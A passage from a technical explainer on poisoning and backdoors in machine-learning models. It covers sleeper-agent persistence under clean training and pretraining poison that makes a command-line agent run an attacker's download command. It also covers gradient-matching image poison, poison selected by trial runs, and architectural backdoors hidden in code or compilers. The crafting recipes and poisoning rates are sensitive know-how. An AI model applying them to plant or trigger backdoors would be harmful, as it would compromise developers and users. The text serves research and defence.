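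Ordinary training can also make a backdoor more specific to its trigger. Souly and colleagues found that their language-switching backdoor sometimes responded to a similar but incorrect trigger. Further clean pretraining quickly corrected these mistaken responses, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, so their study tests whether safety training can remove a backdoor, not whether an outsider could plant one.

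A later replication on the AI Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found that whether a backdoor survives depends heavily on details of training. The researchers trained two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, until the hostile-sentence backdoor worked every time. They then fine-tuned the models without the trigger, either on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate.

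| Model | How the normal answers for planting were written | After training on helpful answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | With hidden reasoning, later deleted | Mostly disabled | Disabled |
| 70 billion | Without hidden reasoning | Still worked | Disabled |
| 70 billion, different optimiser | With hidden reasoning, later deleted | Still worked | Disabled |
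| 8 billion | With hidden reasoning, later deleted | Still worked | Mostly disabled |
| 8 billion | Without hidden reasoning | Still worked | Still worked |

(An optimiser is the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights.)

Hubinger and colleagues had reported that hidden reasoning made backdoors more persistent, but the replication found the opposite. In its runs, backdoors were also harder to remove from the smaller model. However, the replication team easily removed backdoors from several models that other people had built, so they draw no firm conclusion about the effect of model size.

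The pirate training probably worked because the model also applied the new style to prompts with the trigger, answering like a pirate instead of repeating the hostile sentence. When the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so it had only been suppressed, much like the backdoor in the classifier whose clean score fell to −5. In several other runs, the backdoor faded during training on helpful answers, then returned as the same training continued. The researchers don't know why. A developer who tested only when the backdoor was weakest would wrongly conclude that it was gone.

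The learning rate also mattered. Pirate training disabled the backdoor in the larger model in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. The researchers used higher rates than are usual for models of this size, and the models' scores on other tasks fell. Routine fine-tuning would probably be less effective.

### Backdoors in a model someone downloads

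Companies often build agents by downloading an open-weight model and training it on their own tasks. Zhan and colleagues tested what happens if the downloaded model already has a backdoor, using three coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When the agent read code containing a certain comment, the backdoor made the agent send a file of credentials to the attacker.

| Parameters | Attack success rate before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
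|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning weakened these backdoors far more than the argument about $v$ suggests, probably because the clean examples closely resembled the triggered ones. Both were records of an agent fixing software and came from the same collection, but covered different tasks. In all three models, the clean and backdoor gradients pointed in partly opposite directions, so the approximation correctly predicted that fine-tuning would weaken the backdoor.

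Reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. In a variant of the test that placed the trigger early in the agent's work, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, although that is only six more prompts out of 100. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, also found that reinforcement learning made agents better at their tasks without removing a backdoor. This is unsurprising if the trigger never appears during training, because the agent then never carries out the payload and so never gets a low reward for it.

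An attacker can also prepare a backdoored model for the developer's training. Zhan and colleagues gave the backdoored 7-billion-parameter model extra training before release, and its attack success rate after the developer's training was 76% instead of 20%. The attacker needed to know what kind of task the developer would train on, but did not need the developer's data.

These attacks were not always stealthy. The original 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of the tasks on a software benchmark, but the backdoored version solved only 6.7%, so a developer who compared the two would have noticed a problem.

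### From web text to a finished chatbot

An attacker who can only post text on the web has a harder task, because the backdoor has to last through all the later stages of training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to test this from start to finish, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with clean supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. Their simulated attacker did not know the architecture or the format the developer would use for conversations.

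The researchers trained separate models for each of four attacks.

| What the attacker wanted | Needs a trigger | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered answers were gibberish |
| Disclosure of the model's confidential instructions | Yes | Larger models disclosed more than unpoisoned ones did under a hand-written attack |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
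| Preference for a product or a false fact | No | Models favoured the attacker's choice more often |

The harmful-request backdoor still had some effect, since the trigger often made the models incoherent. The researchers suspect their models were not capable enough to learn to give coherent harmful answers. Another possible reason is that safety training consists largely of harmful requests followed by refusals, so it works directly against this payload. Ordinary post-training does not specifically train models against answering a strange phrase with gibberish.

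After later training, the gibberish backdoor was almost as strong at a poisoning rate of 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still clearly worked at 0.001%, or about a million poisoned tokens.

Souly and colleagues had less success, and report in an appendix that their pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training. One reason may be that Zhang, Rando and colleagues wrote their poison as conversations, which is also how a chatbot later receives the trigger. This is a guess, since the two teams' experiments also differed in other ways.

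### An agent that runs an attacker's command

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues showed that poisoning only the pretraining data can make a finished agent take a harmful action. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 short documents in their most effective design.

The later training used only clean data. It began with supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, including shell commands, general instructions and safe answers to harmful requests. Direct preference optimisation on safety data followed, then reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with automatic checks. This produced an agent that turns a user's request into computer commands.

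The payload was a command that downloaded a program from the attacker's server and ran it. The command was fixed, but the attacker could replace the program on the server at any time, even after the agent was in use.

The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths may already exist on that company's computers, so an employee could activate the backdoor with a normal request. The agents responded almost equally often to paths that did and did not appear in the poisoned documents, which means they had learned a general pattern.

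Hu and colleagues tested the attack by giving each agent about 1,000 prompts and having it answer each one 32 times. For their headline figure, they counted a prompt as a success if the attacker's command appeared in any of the 32 answers. An appendix gives the share of individual answers that contained the command. The table shows averages over three training runs, measured after all the clean training.

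| Parameters | File path, any of 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

A single request with the file path therefore made the largest model produce the attacker's command about half the time, not 92.7%. That is still a serious failure for a program that can run commands.

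The rare string's two figures also show that the risk was uneven. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each attempt, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{32} \approx 44\%$$

The actual share was 10.5%. The successes were concentrated on about a tenth of the prompts, where the command appeared in roughly one answer in six, so repeating a prompt outside that group would not help an attacker much.

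Clean fine-tuning made these backdoors work more often. Right after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts for only 30.2% of file-path prompts, because it had not yet learned the format of the agent's conversations. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 92.0%, and the two later stages hardly changed it. For the rare string, the rate rose from 0.4% to 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning and ended at 10.5%.

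In control tests, unpoisoned models never produced the command, with or without a trigger. The poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of 300 command-line requests. When the researchers removed the rare string from the test prompts, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. The poisoned models did about as well as the unpoisoned ones on ordinary benchmarks, so a developer would see no loss of ability.

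Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the tasks rather than the triggers. The file-path prompts were requests to set up software or machines, where downloading and running something is a plausible response. For the rare string, the researchers deliberately excluded requests that involved downloads or installation. They also don't report testing the same set-up requests with unrelated paths, which would show how much the backdoor depends on the company's name.

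### Stating the rule or showing it

The results in the table come from documents that stated the attacker's rule as if it were a technical fact. These documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note describing a software change, and mentioned in passing that the trigger goes with the command. Hu and colleagues compared them with sample conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command.

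The sample conversations worked much worse, although they look more like the behaviour the attacker wants. With them, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command for 3.2% of file-path prompts and 0.0% of rare-string prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a model learns a way of responding from poisoned sample conversations, then learns a different way from thousands of clean conversations in post-training. A rule stated in the poisoned data is more like a piece of knowledge. The agent learns to use a command line from clean examples, but none of them includes a statement that the rule is false, so the agent can still apply it in a conversation format that was never in the poisoned data. The gradients from clean conversations would overlap more with those from poisoned conversations than with those from the stated rule.

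The experiment doesn't establish this explanation. The sample conversations produced very low rates at every stage, including right after pretraining, so the model may never have learned a rule general enough to use, leaving post-training little to erase. The documents that stated the rule also came in 50 styles, compared with 20 for the conversations, and the extra variety may have helped.

Either way, the result is bad for developers who filter their data, because a filter can look for conversation markers in web text, but a sentence in a technical document has none.

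### Model size and the number of documents

For both triggers, the attack became more effective with each increase in model size. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. The study tested only three sizes, with three runs of each, so it is uncertain how steeply effectiveness rises with size. For example, the three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% on the file-path test.

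The researchers also tried less poison, but only in single runs. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string.

| Poisoned documents | Poisoning rate | Any of 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The agent did slightly better with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. The result shows that so little poison can leave a trace that survives all the clean training, since the command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger. But the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts, and most of the 32 answers to those prompts were harmless. With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in every model the researchers tried.

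This is consistent with the finding that 250 documents are enough to make a model write gibberish. The agent has to produce a working command that contains the attacker's address, whereas any random text counts as gibberish. The agent's backdoor also had to survive post-training and work in a new format, while Souly and colleagues tested theirs on the same kind of text they had poisoned.

The two attackers used similar amounts of poison measured in tokens, because their documents also differed in length. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, and the 2,500 documents in the agent experiment contained about 500,000.

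The claim that the number of documents needed stays nearly constant as models grow could also hold for the agent's backdoor, but with a much higher number. The experiments don't settle this. In another single run, 50,000 documents in 40 billion tokens gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model a rate of 20.8% with the rare string. The larger model, with the same number of documents and more clean text, had a rate of only 0.8%. Runs vary too much for one comparison to separate the effects of model size, clean data and luck. A run with 2,500 documents, the file path and the 4-billion-parameter model would probably be the most informative test of a small attack, but nobody has reported one.

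No one has tested this attack at the scale of a commercial model. The largest model in the experiment had 4 billion parameters. The experiment also left out mid-training, a stage for which the K2-Horizon team used 19 times as much text as these models were trained on in all of pretraining. Mid-training might weaken a backdoor, or it might leave it intact, as most of the clean data did in this experiment.

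The payload was also a fixed command that the model could memorise. An attacker might prefer an agent that adapts its commands to the computer it is on, or that adds a different subtle flaw to each program it edits. The models in *Sleeper Agents* did write varied insecure code, but their makers had fine-tuned them extensively to do so. It is unknown whether a small amount of poisoned web text could plant such flexible behaviour, and whether that behaviour would survive post-training.

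## Crafting poison on a copy of the victim's model

An attacker who wants every poisoned photograph to look ordinary and keep its correct label can only make changes too small to notice. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, consists of 150,528 numbers, and most small changes to them would not help the attacker.

A single gradient computation shows how quickly the attacker's aim would improve if any one of the image's 150,528 numbers went up slightly. The computation passes through every layer of a network and uses its weights, so the attacker needs a working copy of some network. The victim's finished model doesn't exist until the developer has trained on the poison, so the attacker has to use a surrogate. A published architecture with public weights is a ready-made one.

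### Gradient matching

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) showed how an attacker can craft poison using a single public model. Like feature collision, the attack uses only correctly labelled training images to make a network give one chosen photograph the wrong label, but it also works when the developer trains the whole network from scratch.

Gradient matching alters other images so that training on them pushes the weights in nearly the same direction as a copy of the target photograph $x_t$ with the wrong label $y_p$ would. Let $g_t = \nabla_w \ell(y_p, x_t, w)$ be the gradient for the mislabelled target, and let $g_p$ be the sum of the gradients for the altered images with their correct labels. The attacker chooses small pixel changes $\Delta$ to minimise

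$$B(\Delta) = 1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p(\Delta)}{\|g_t\| \, \|g_p(\Delta)\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $B$ is zero when they point the same way. The formula ignores the gradients' lengths because they vary too much during training to match.

1. The attacker takes a trained network with the architecture the developer will use, and keeps its weights fixed.
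2. They select some training images from the class they want the target to end up in, and add small random changes.
3. They randomly shift, crop or mirror these images, as the developer's training software probably will, and compute $B$.
4. They adjust the pixels to reduce $B$, without moving any colour value by more than a set limit, such as 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.
5. After 250 rounds of steps 3 and 4 they stop. They repeat the process from eight random starting points and keep the version with the lowest $B$.

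Suppose a network has two weights and the gradient of the loss on the mislabelled target is (3, 4). An ordinary photograph of a dog has gradient (4, −3). The dot product of the two gradients is zero, so a small training step on the photograph hardly changes the target's loss. If the attacker alters the photograph until its gradient is (4, 0), the dot product becomes 12, and a training step on it with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the target's loss by about 0.12. The same approximation describes how clean training can weaken or strengthen a backdoor, but here the attacker makes the dot product positive on purpose.

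The attacker aligns the gradients at one set of weights, but the developer's network passes through thousands of others during training. Geiping and colleagues prove that training lowers the loss on the mislabelled target as long as the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough, but they can't guarantee that the gradients will stay aligned. When they measured the alignment in a ResNet-18, it stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but turned negative after an early phase when the network was trained on clean data.

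The attack succeeds much more often when step 3 imitates the developer's random crops. In a test on CIFAR-10, it always succeeded when the developer used no such alterations. When the developer did use them, it succeeded 32.5% of the time if the attacker had not allowed for them and 91.25% of the time if the attacker had.

### Poisoning ImageNet in four hours

In these experiments, the grey-box attacker knew the victim's architecture but not its starting weights, the order of its training batches or the exact crops. The attacker needed only one trained network and the images they were going to alter, not the whole training set.

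This made it practical to poison large datasets. ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and training a classifier on it takes considerable computing power. Geiping and colleagues instead downloaded a standard pretrained network and finished the poison in less than four hours on a graphics processor. They estimate that MetaPoison, an earlier method that needs many partly trained surrogates, would have taken more than 500 days of processor time, at least 3,000 times as long.

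With 0.05% of the images altered by at most 8 colour levels, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. That is eight successes out of ten, because the ImageNet tests used ten target photographs and trained one network for each.

Two features of the test favoured the attacker. All the altered images came from a single class, and with 1,000 classes of similar size, 0.05% of ImageNet is about half of a class. An attacker who could upload only a few photographs of Labradors would be much worse off. The downloaded network had also been trained on clean versions of the photographs the victim would use. No public model would match a company's private dataset so closely.

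Filtering did little against the poison. In a test on CIFAR-10, 2,000 of the 5,000 images in a class were poisoned. An outlier filter discarded 500 images, of which 248 were poisoned. Discarding 500 at random would have caught about 200. Differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the effect of any one example, reduced the attack's success. But lowering the success rate below 15% also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by more than 20 percentage points.

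### What knowing the architecture is worth

Geiping and colleagues also tested their poison on architectures they had not made it for, using a benchmark of 100 fixed attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacker could alter 1% of the images by up to 8 colour levels. The table gives the attack success rate for each victim architecture.

| Surrogates used to make the poison | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
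|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Poison made on one ResNet-18 worked almost as well on MobileNet-V2, which also has shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers. It mostly failed on VGG11, an older design without these shortcuts. Using four ResNet-18s didn't help against VGG11, because they differed only in their weights and gave the attacker no information about how a VGG network would respond.

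The mixed set raised the success rate on VGG11 from 8% to 35%. That gain of 27 percentage points is the best available estimate of how much it helps an attacker to know that the victim's architecture is one of three candidates, without knowing which one. Preparing for all three barely lowered the success rate against ResNet-18. Each rate comes from 100 attacks, so the difference between 49% and 55% could easily be chance.

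The table doesn't show how much knowing the victim's exact architecture would help, because nobody made poison on VGG11 alone. VGG11 may be harder to poison, in which case 35% could be close to the best anyone would achieve. The table also has no results for poison made on a mix of architectures and used against one outside the mix, which is what an attacker would face if the victim's architecture were secret.

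*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) found that poison could transfer better than this. Their method simulates two training steps on the poisoned data, then adjusts the images to reduce the loss on the mislabelled target. Poison made with a single surrogate worked only on that network at that stage of its training, so they used 24 surrogates, each at a different stage, and restarted each with new random weights when it finished training.

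Huang and colleagues tested poison made on each of three architectures against the other two, altering 1% of CIFAR-10 to make networks mistake birds for dogs. Poison made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other two, one of which was VGG13. Poison made on VGG13 did much worse against ResNet20. The researchers suggest that this is because their VGG13 lacked batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers and may keep poison from becoming too specific to one network. An attacker can therefore gain more from a surrogate whose poison works well on other architectures than from one that resembles the victim's model.

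The difference between 70% and 8% probably comes more from the tests than from the architectures. Huang and colleagues allowed small colour shifts as well as pixel changes, used only one pair of classes, and by default trained the victim models without random crops or weight decay. When Geiping and colleagues ran MetaPoison against a ResNet-18 with more realistic training, it succeeded 42.5% of the time, compared with 90% for gradient matching. Transfer rates measured under easy conditions are a poor guide to how well an attack would work against a real developer.

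### A service that hides everything

Both teams also attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trained image classifiers without revealing the architecture or training method. Customers uploaded a dataset and chose little more than a time budget and a speed grade.

Huang and colleagues crafted poison on ResNet20 and uploaded the poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset to a model-training service. When they altered 0.5% of the images, the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time across 20 trained models. Geiping and colleagues tried the harder case of ImageNet. They altered 0.1% of the images by up to 32 colour levels, four times the limit in their transfer benchmark, and had the service train five models. For the one target photograph they tested, an otter, all five models ranked the attacker's label among the five most likely, but only one ranked it first.

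Hiding the model therefore didn't prevent the attack, though it succeeded much less often than on a known architecture. It's unclear how much of the drop came from secrecy. Google's network may also have been harder to poison, or its training method may have differed in a way that mattered more than the architecture.

### Why poison transfers

Demontis and colleagues worked out which properties of the surrogate and the target determine how well an attack transfers. Suppose an attacker changes a poisoned example by a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that looks best on the surrogate. The loss that the target model has on clean validation data, after training on the poison, then rises by approximately

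$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon \, \|\nabla_x L\| \cos\theta$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the target's gradient with respect to the poisoned example $x$, including the effect of $x$ on the trained weights, and $\theta$ is the angle between this gradient and the surrogate's. Gradient matching instead uses gradients with respect to the weights.

The length of the target's gradient measures its sensitivity, which the attacker cannot change. The cosine measures how closely the surrogate's gradient aligns with the target's. An attacker with full access to the target has a cosine of 1, so the cosine is the share of that attacker's damage that a surrogate can achieve. With a cosine of 0.6, a change of the same size would do 60% as much damage. In this approximation, using a surrogate can never do more damage than having full access to the target.

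The variance of the surrogate's loss also affects whether the poison works on the target. This variance is how much the loss at a given point would change if the attacker trained the surrogate on a different sample of similar data. If it is high, the attacker may be exploiting a quirk of one surrogate that the target doesn't share.

The researchers tested the theory by trying to lower the accuracy of classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 500 clean training images and up to 125 poisoned ones. Alignment predicted transfer well. Variance mattered less than it does for evasion attacks, and among support vector machines, poison crafted on higher-variance surrogates transferred better. The best surrogate usually had about the same regularisation (the penalty on large weights) as the target. Regularisation is a training setting, so an attacker who knows the architecture could still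 choose the wrong value.

In some cases, poison made on a surrogate did more damage than poison made on the target. The formula rules this out, but it holds only for small changes. Over larger distances, even an attacker with full access to the target can follow its gradient and get stuck at a point where every small change makes the poison worse, although much better poison exists further away. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a smoother surrogate can lead the attacker past such points.

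The researchers made all their poison on simple classifiers, because nobody then had an efficient way to compute this kind of poison for deep networks. Neural networks held up well against poison made on the most heavily regularised linear surrogates. The theory fits the pattern in the ResNet and VGG results, but it doesn't predict the figures.

An attacker can also match the architecture exactly and fail because the developer trains it in another way. Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, used ResNet-18 for every victim and let the attacker slightly alter every training image. One existing attack lowered the accuracy of ordinary supervised training on CIFAR-10 from 94.59% to 18.47%. When the researchers trained the same architecture on the same images by contrastive learning, accuracy fell only from 91.18% to 88.81%. (Contrastive learning uses no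 labels at first. It teaches a network to give two altered versions of one picture similar features, and different pictures different ones.)

Poison designed for that form of contrastive learning lowered the accuracy of models trained that way to 38.70%, but models trained with supervision still reached 93.80%. Liu and colleagues then made poison using both kinds of training in turn. With that poison, none of the six methods they tested gave a developer more than 41.72% accuracy. As with the mixed set of architectures, the attacker could prepare for the developer's likely choices without knowing the actual one.

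### Gradients for text

Gradient methods are harder to use on text than on images, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but can only replace a token or leave it alone. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, solved this by treating each position in a document as a weighted blend of every token in the vocabulary. They adjusted the blends by gradient matching, as if they were pixels, then drew real tokens from the result.

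The researchers wanted to let the owner of a dataset check whether someone had trained a language model on it. The owner picks a secret prompt and response, both made of random tokens, and neither appears in the training data. Instead, the poisoned documents have gradients similar to those that training on the secret prompt and response would produce. The researchers trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with poison making up less than 0.005% of the tokens.

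With the largest model, the chance of seeing such a strong response to the secret prompt without the poison was about 1 in $10^{55}$. This is overwhelming evidence that the model had learned from the dataset, but not that it would write the secret response. The test only counted how many of the secret tokens were among the model's 20 most likely predictions. A random token has a 0.04% chance of being there, so a few hits are enough to rule out coincidence. An attacker who wants to control what a model writes needs a much stronger effect.

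Bouaziz and colleagues assumed that the dataset's owner knows the victim's architecture and tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) and has a clean model trained in a similar way. They then tested surrogates that differed in size from the victim. Against a victim with 135 million parameters, a surrogate of the same size produced the weakest poison and one with 1.4 billion parameters produced the strongest, so knowing the victim's dimensions gave no advantage in this test. But all the models shared a design and a tokenizer, and nobody has tested whether the poison transfers to a different tokenizer.

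The method is of little use to an ordinary attacker. Putting the secret prompt and response directly in the training data worked better and needed no surrogate. The computed documents also read like unrelated words, and a standard quality filter rejected every one. Although gradients help hide poison in images, they made this text poison easier to detect.

In *Infusion* (2026), Rosser, Kirk and colleagues make small edits to existing training documents. They choose the edits using influence functions, which estimate how changing one example would alter the trained model's weights. They report that editing 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training data could be about as effective as inserting openly poisoned examples, and that the edits transferred between architectures. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), however, the method reliably changes behaviour only in image models, and its effects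 on language models fade as training continues.

### Testing poison instead of computing it

For fine-tuning, an attacker may do better by trial and error. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) asked which examples an attacker should poison when the trigger, the payload and the number of examples are fixed. In three backdoor tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, success rates ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on the choice of examples.

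The researchers first fine-tune the model on a few hundred random sets of poisoned examples and measure how well each backdoor works. They use these results to train a small language model to predict a set's success from its text. This predictor scores 500,000 new sets, and the researchers test ten of them, mostly the most promising, then train the predictor on the results. They never inspect the victim's weights or gradients.

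| Method, with 1,500 fine-tuning runs each | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Learned predictor, no access to the model's internals | 77% |
| Best gradient-based ranking | 56% |
| Best of 1,500 random sets | 56% |

At this budget, the gradient-based ranking did no better on average than picking the best of many random sets. The ranking scores each example separately, but poisoned examples affect one another. In one test, the best pair found by a step-by-step search had no effect, but adding a third example raised the success rate to 33%, and adding a fourth raised it to 76%. Four copies of the best single example had no effect. Gradients were more useful when the attacker could do only about ten runs.

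These attacks were fragile. The fine-tuning sets had only 100 or 200 clean examples, and the attacker's trial runs used the same clean data as the developer. When the researchers doubled the clean data but kept the same poison, the success rate fell to zero under the training method they had used to search for the poison. With ordinary batches, it still reached 71% in some runs.

Open weights help this attacker even without gradients, because they let the attacker run 1,500 trials in private. The attacker can also use a fine-tuning service instead of open weights. Muhamed and colleagues used one that hid the model's internals and reached 72% with 200 runs on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, while random sets averaged 16%. But the service's operator could notice hundreds of nearly identical jobs.

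Access to a model other than the victim's helped the attacker less. The researchers tested sets chosen for Llama 3 on nine other models, comparing the best of ten chosen sets with the best of ten random ones. The chosen sets did better on six of the nine models in two of the backdoor tests, but on only four in the third.

### Which attacks gain from openness

Attackers gain the largest measured advantage when they know the exact weights the developer will start from. When Huang and colleagues had the victim fine-tune a network that the attacker also had, altering about 25 images out of 50,000 was enough for the attack to succeed every time. When the victim trained from scratch, 500 altered images gave success rates of 40% to 90%, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. Public weights therefore reduced the amount of poison needed at least twentyfold in these tests, because the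 attacker no longer had to prepare for every possible starting point. Companies that fine-tune a downloaded model on data from outsiders are in the same position as the victim who fine-tuned.

Knowing only the architecture helps an attacker less than having a copy of the model, and the attacker can get much of that benefit by guessing. The 27-point gain on VGG11 came from including the right architecture in a set of three. A short list of public architectures will often contain something close to a secret one. Attackers can also use other developers' public weights instead of training their own surrogates. Keeping a model closed doesn't prevent this if similar models are available.

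Subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's trait from unrelated data such as lists of numbers, also seems to depend on shared weights. It works when both models started from the same base model, but researchers who trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o found almost no effect. An attacker using it would probably need the victim's base model, which is easy to get only if its developer has released it.

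*Phantom Transfer* removes that requirement. A model instructed to admire a certain figure writes short answers to ordinary questions, and filters delete every answer that refers to the figure. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still come to favour the figure, even when they belong to a different family. With answers written by Gemma 3, the attack promoting Ronald Reagan succeeded 96% of the time on a Qwen model and 74% on a Llama model, but only 6% on Gemma 4, Gemma 3's successor. It also worked on GPT-4.1, whose weights are secret. However, the attacker must poison a large part of the fine-tuning set. Most of the experiments used only poisoned answers, and success depended on their share of the data rather than their number.

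Attacks that openly pair a trigger with a payload gain no measurable advantage from knowing the architecture. The sunglasses backdoor, the gibberish backdoor and the agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues all worked without it. The attacker writes the desired association into the training data, and the victim's training process finds the weights that produce it. This poison lacks the invisibility that gradients can give poisoned images, but no one will read most of the documents in a pretraining set of trillions of tokens.

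## Weak points that published designs and weights expose

An attacker can download a published model and distribute an altered copy instead of poisoning training data. They can put a backdoor in a part of the model that users rarely check, such as a line of the architecture's code, a few unused neurons or the small program that formats conversations. They then have to persuade someone to use their copy.

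### A branch that survives retraining

Developers often copy an architecture's code from a public site and train the model from scratch on their own data. This replaces all the old weights, which removes any backdoor stored in them. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues put the backdoor in the code instead.

In a normal image network, each layer works on the output of the one before. After a few layers, the attacker can't predict what form the trigger will take, because that depends on weights the victim hasn't trained yet. The researchers therefore added a branch that carries the original picture straight to a later layer. The branch has no weights. It multiplies a measure of very bright pixels in a small area by a measure of very dark ones, so a plain white or plain black patch gives a number near zero and a tiny checkerboard gives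 a large one. The branch adds this number to the later layer's signals. On ordinary pictures the number is almost zero, so the network trains as usual, but a checkerboard makes it large enough to overwhelm the other signals.

In the earlier classifier with a trigger weight $v$, poisoned examples had to raise $v$ step by step. An added branch is like writing a large constant $c$ into the code in place of $v$:

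$$s = w \cdot x + c z$$

Training changes $w$ but never $c$. If $z$ is 0 for every clean example, training on clean data also won't teach the other weights to compensate for the branch. A crude detector that sometimes fires on ordinary pictures is less durable, because the network can learn to subtract the branch's signal.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared the branch with two backdoors, one made by poisoning data with the *BadNets* method and the other by editing a trained network's weights by hand.

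| What the victim does | Poisoned data | Hand-edited weights | Added branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the model as supplied | 10.1% accuracy with the trigger | 19.6% | 10.0% |
| Fine-tunes it on another country's road signs | Backdoor fades slowly | Gone after one pass through the data | Still works |
| Discards the weights and retrains on photographs of faces | Gone | Gone | Still works |

Random guessing would give 10% in the first row. In the retraining test, the checkerboard cut the new network's accuracy to about an eighth of its normal level. But the attacker couldn't choose which wrong answer the network gave, because that also depended on the victim's future weights.

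Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed this limit. They built logic gates, the simple yes-or-no operations that make up computer chips, out of standard machine-learning operations that have no weights. With enough gates, a branch can detect any pattern the attacker likes. One of their constructions is

$$f^*(x) = f(x)\,(1 - d(x))$$

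where $f$ is the victim's network and $d(x)$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. On a triggered input the output is zero, whatever weights $f$ has. Multiplying by zero also blocks the gradient, so the victim couldn't remove the backdoor even by training on triggered pictures with correct labels. Other constructions change the output after the network has computed it, which lets the attacker pick the answer.

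The researchers tested twelve types of architectural backdoor, mainly with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All twelve had an attack success rate of 100% and left clean accuracy unchanged. When they trained clean and backdoored networks from the same random seed, the weights were identical, so nobody could have found the backdoor by studying the weights. Six of the twelve types needed fewer than ten extra lines of code. Eleven slowed the network by between 3.5% and 8%, and the other made it more than a hundred times slower, which any user would notice.

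*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, an Alan Turing Institute survey by Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), credits Langford and colleagues with a more striking result. After the researchers reset the weights and retrained the network on ImageNet, an architectural backdoor reportedly still succeeded 96.2% of the time, while a BadNets backdoor's success rate fell below 2%. The main text of Langford and colleagues' 2024 preprint does not describe this experiment, and its comparison with BadNets involves no retraining. The figures may come from the version published at a 2025 conference. Until someone traces them, the retraining test by Bober-Irizar and colleagues is better evidence, and it supports the same conclusion.

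The survey also reports that only 37% of "professional reviewers" noticed an injected backdoor. The participants were in fact 11 people from one university's computer science department, including five undergraduates and five doctoral students. They had two minutes to inspect each model's code and knew it might contain a backdoor. The counts for each architecture show that they found the backdoor in 11 of 30 inspections of altered code. They also suspected something harmless in 10 of 25 inspections of clean code. Langford and colleagues call these results anecdotal, which is fair for such a small group.

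Many developers could plausibly still miss a few extra lines. Several slightly different versions of ResNet-18 already circulate, so a small discrepancy doesn't look suspicious. Designs produced by automated search are even harder to check because they are full of odd connections and unexplained numbers. However, the branch has to read something the attacker can interpret without knowing the weights, such as the raw input or the final output, so a careful inspector has only a few places to check.

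An attacker can also add the branch after the victim has checked the code. Before a model runs on particular hardware, a compiler translates its design into low-level instructions. ImpNet describes an attack in which a compromised compiler inserts the trigger detector during this translation, so neither the original code nor the weights contain the backdoor.

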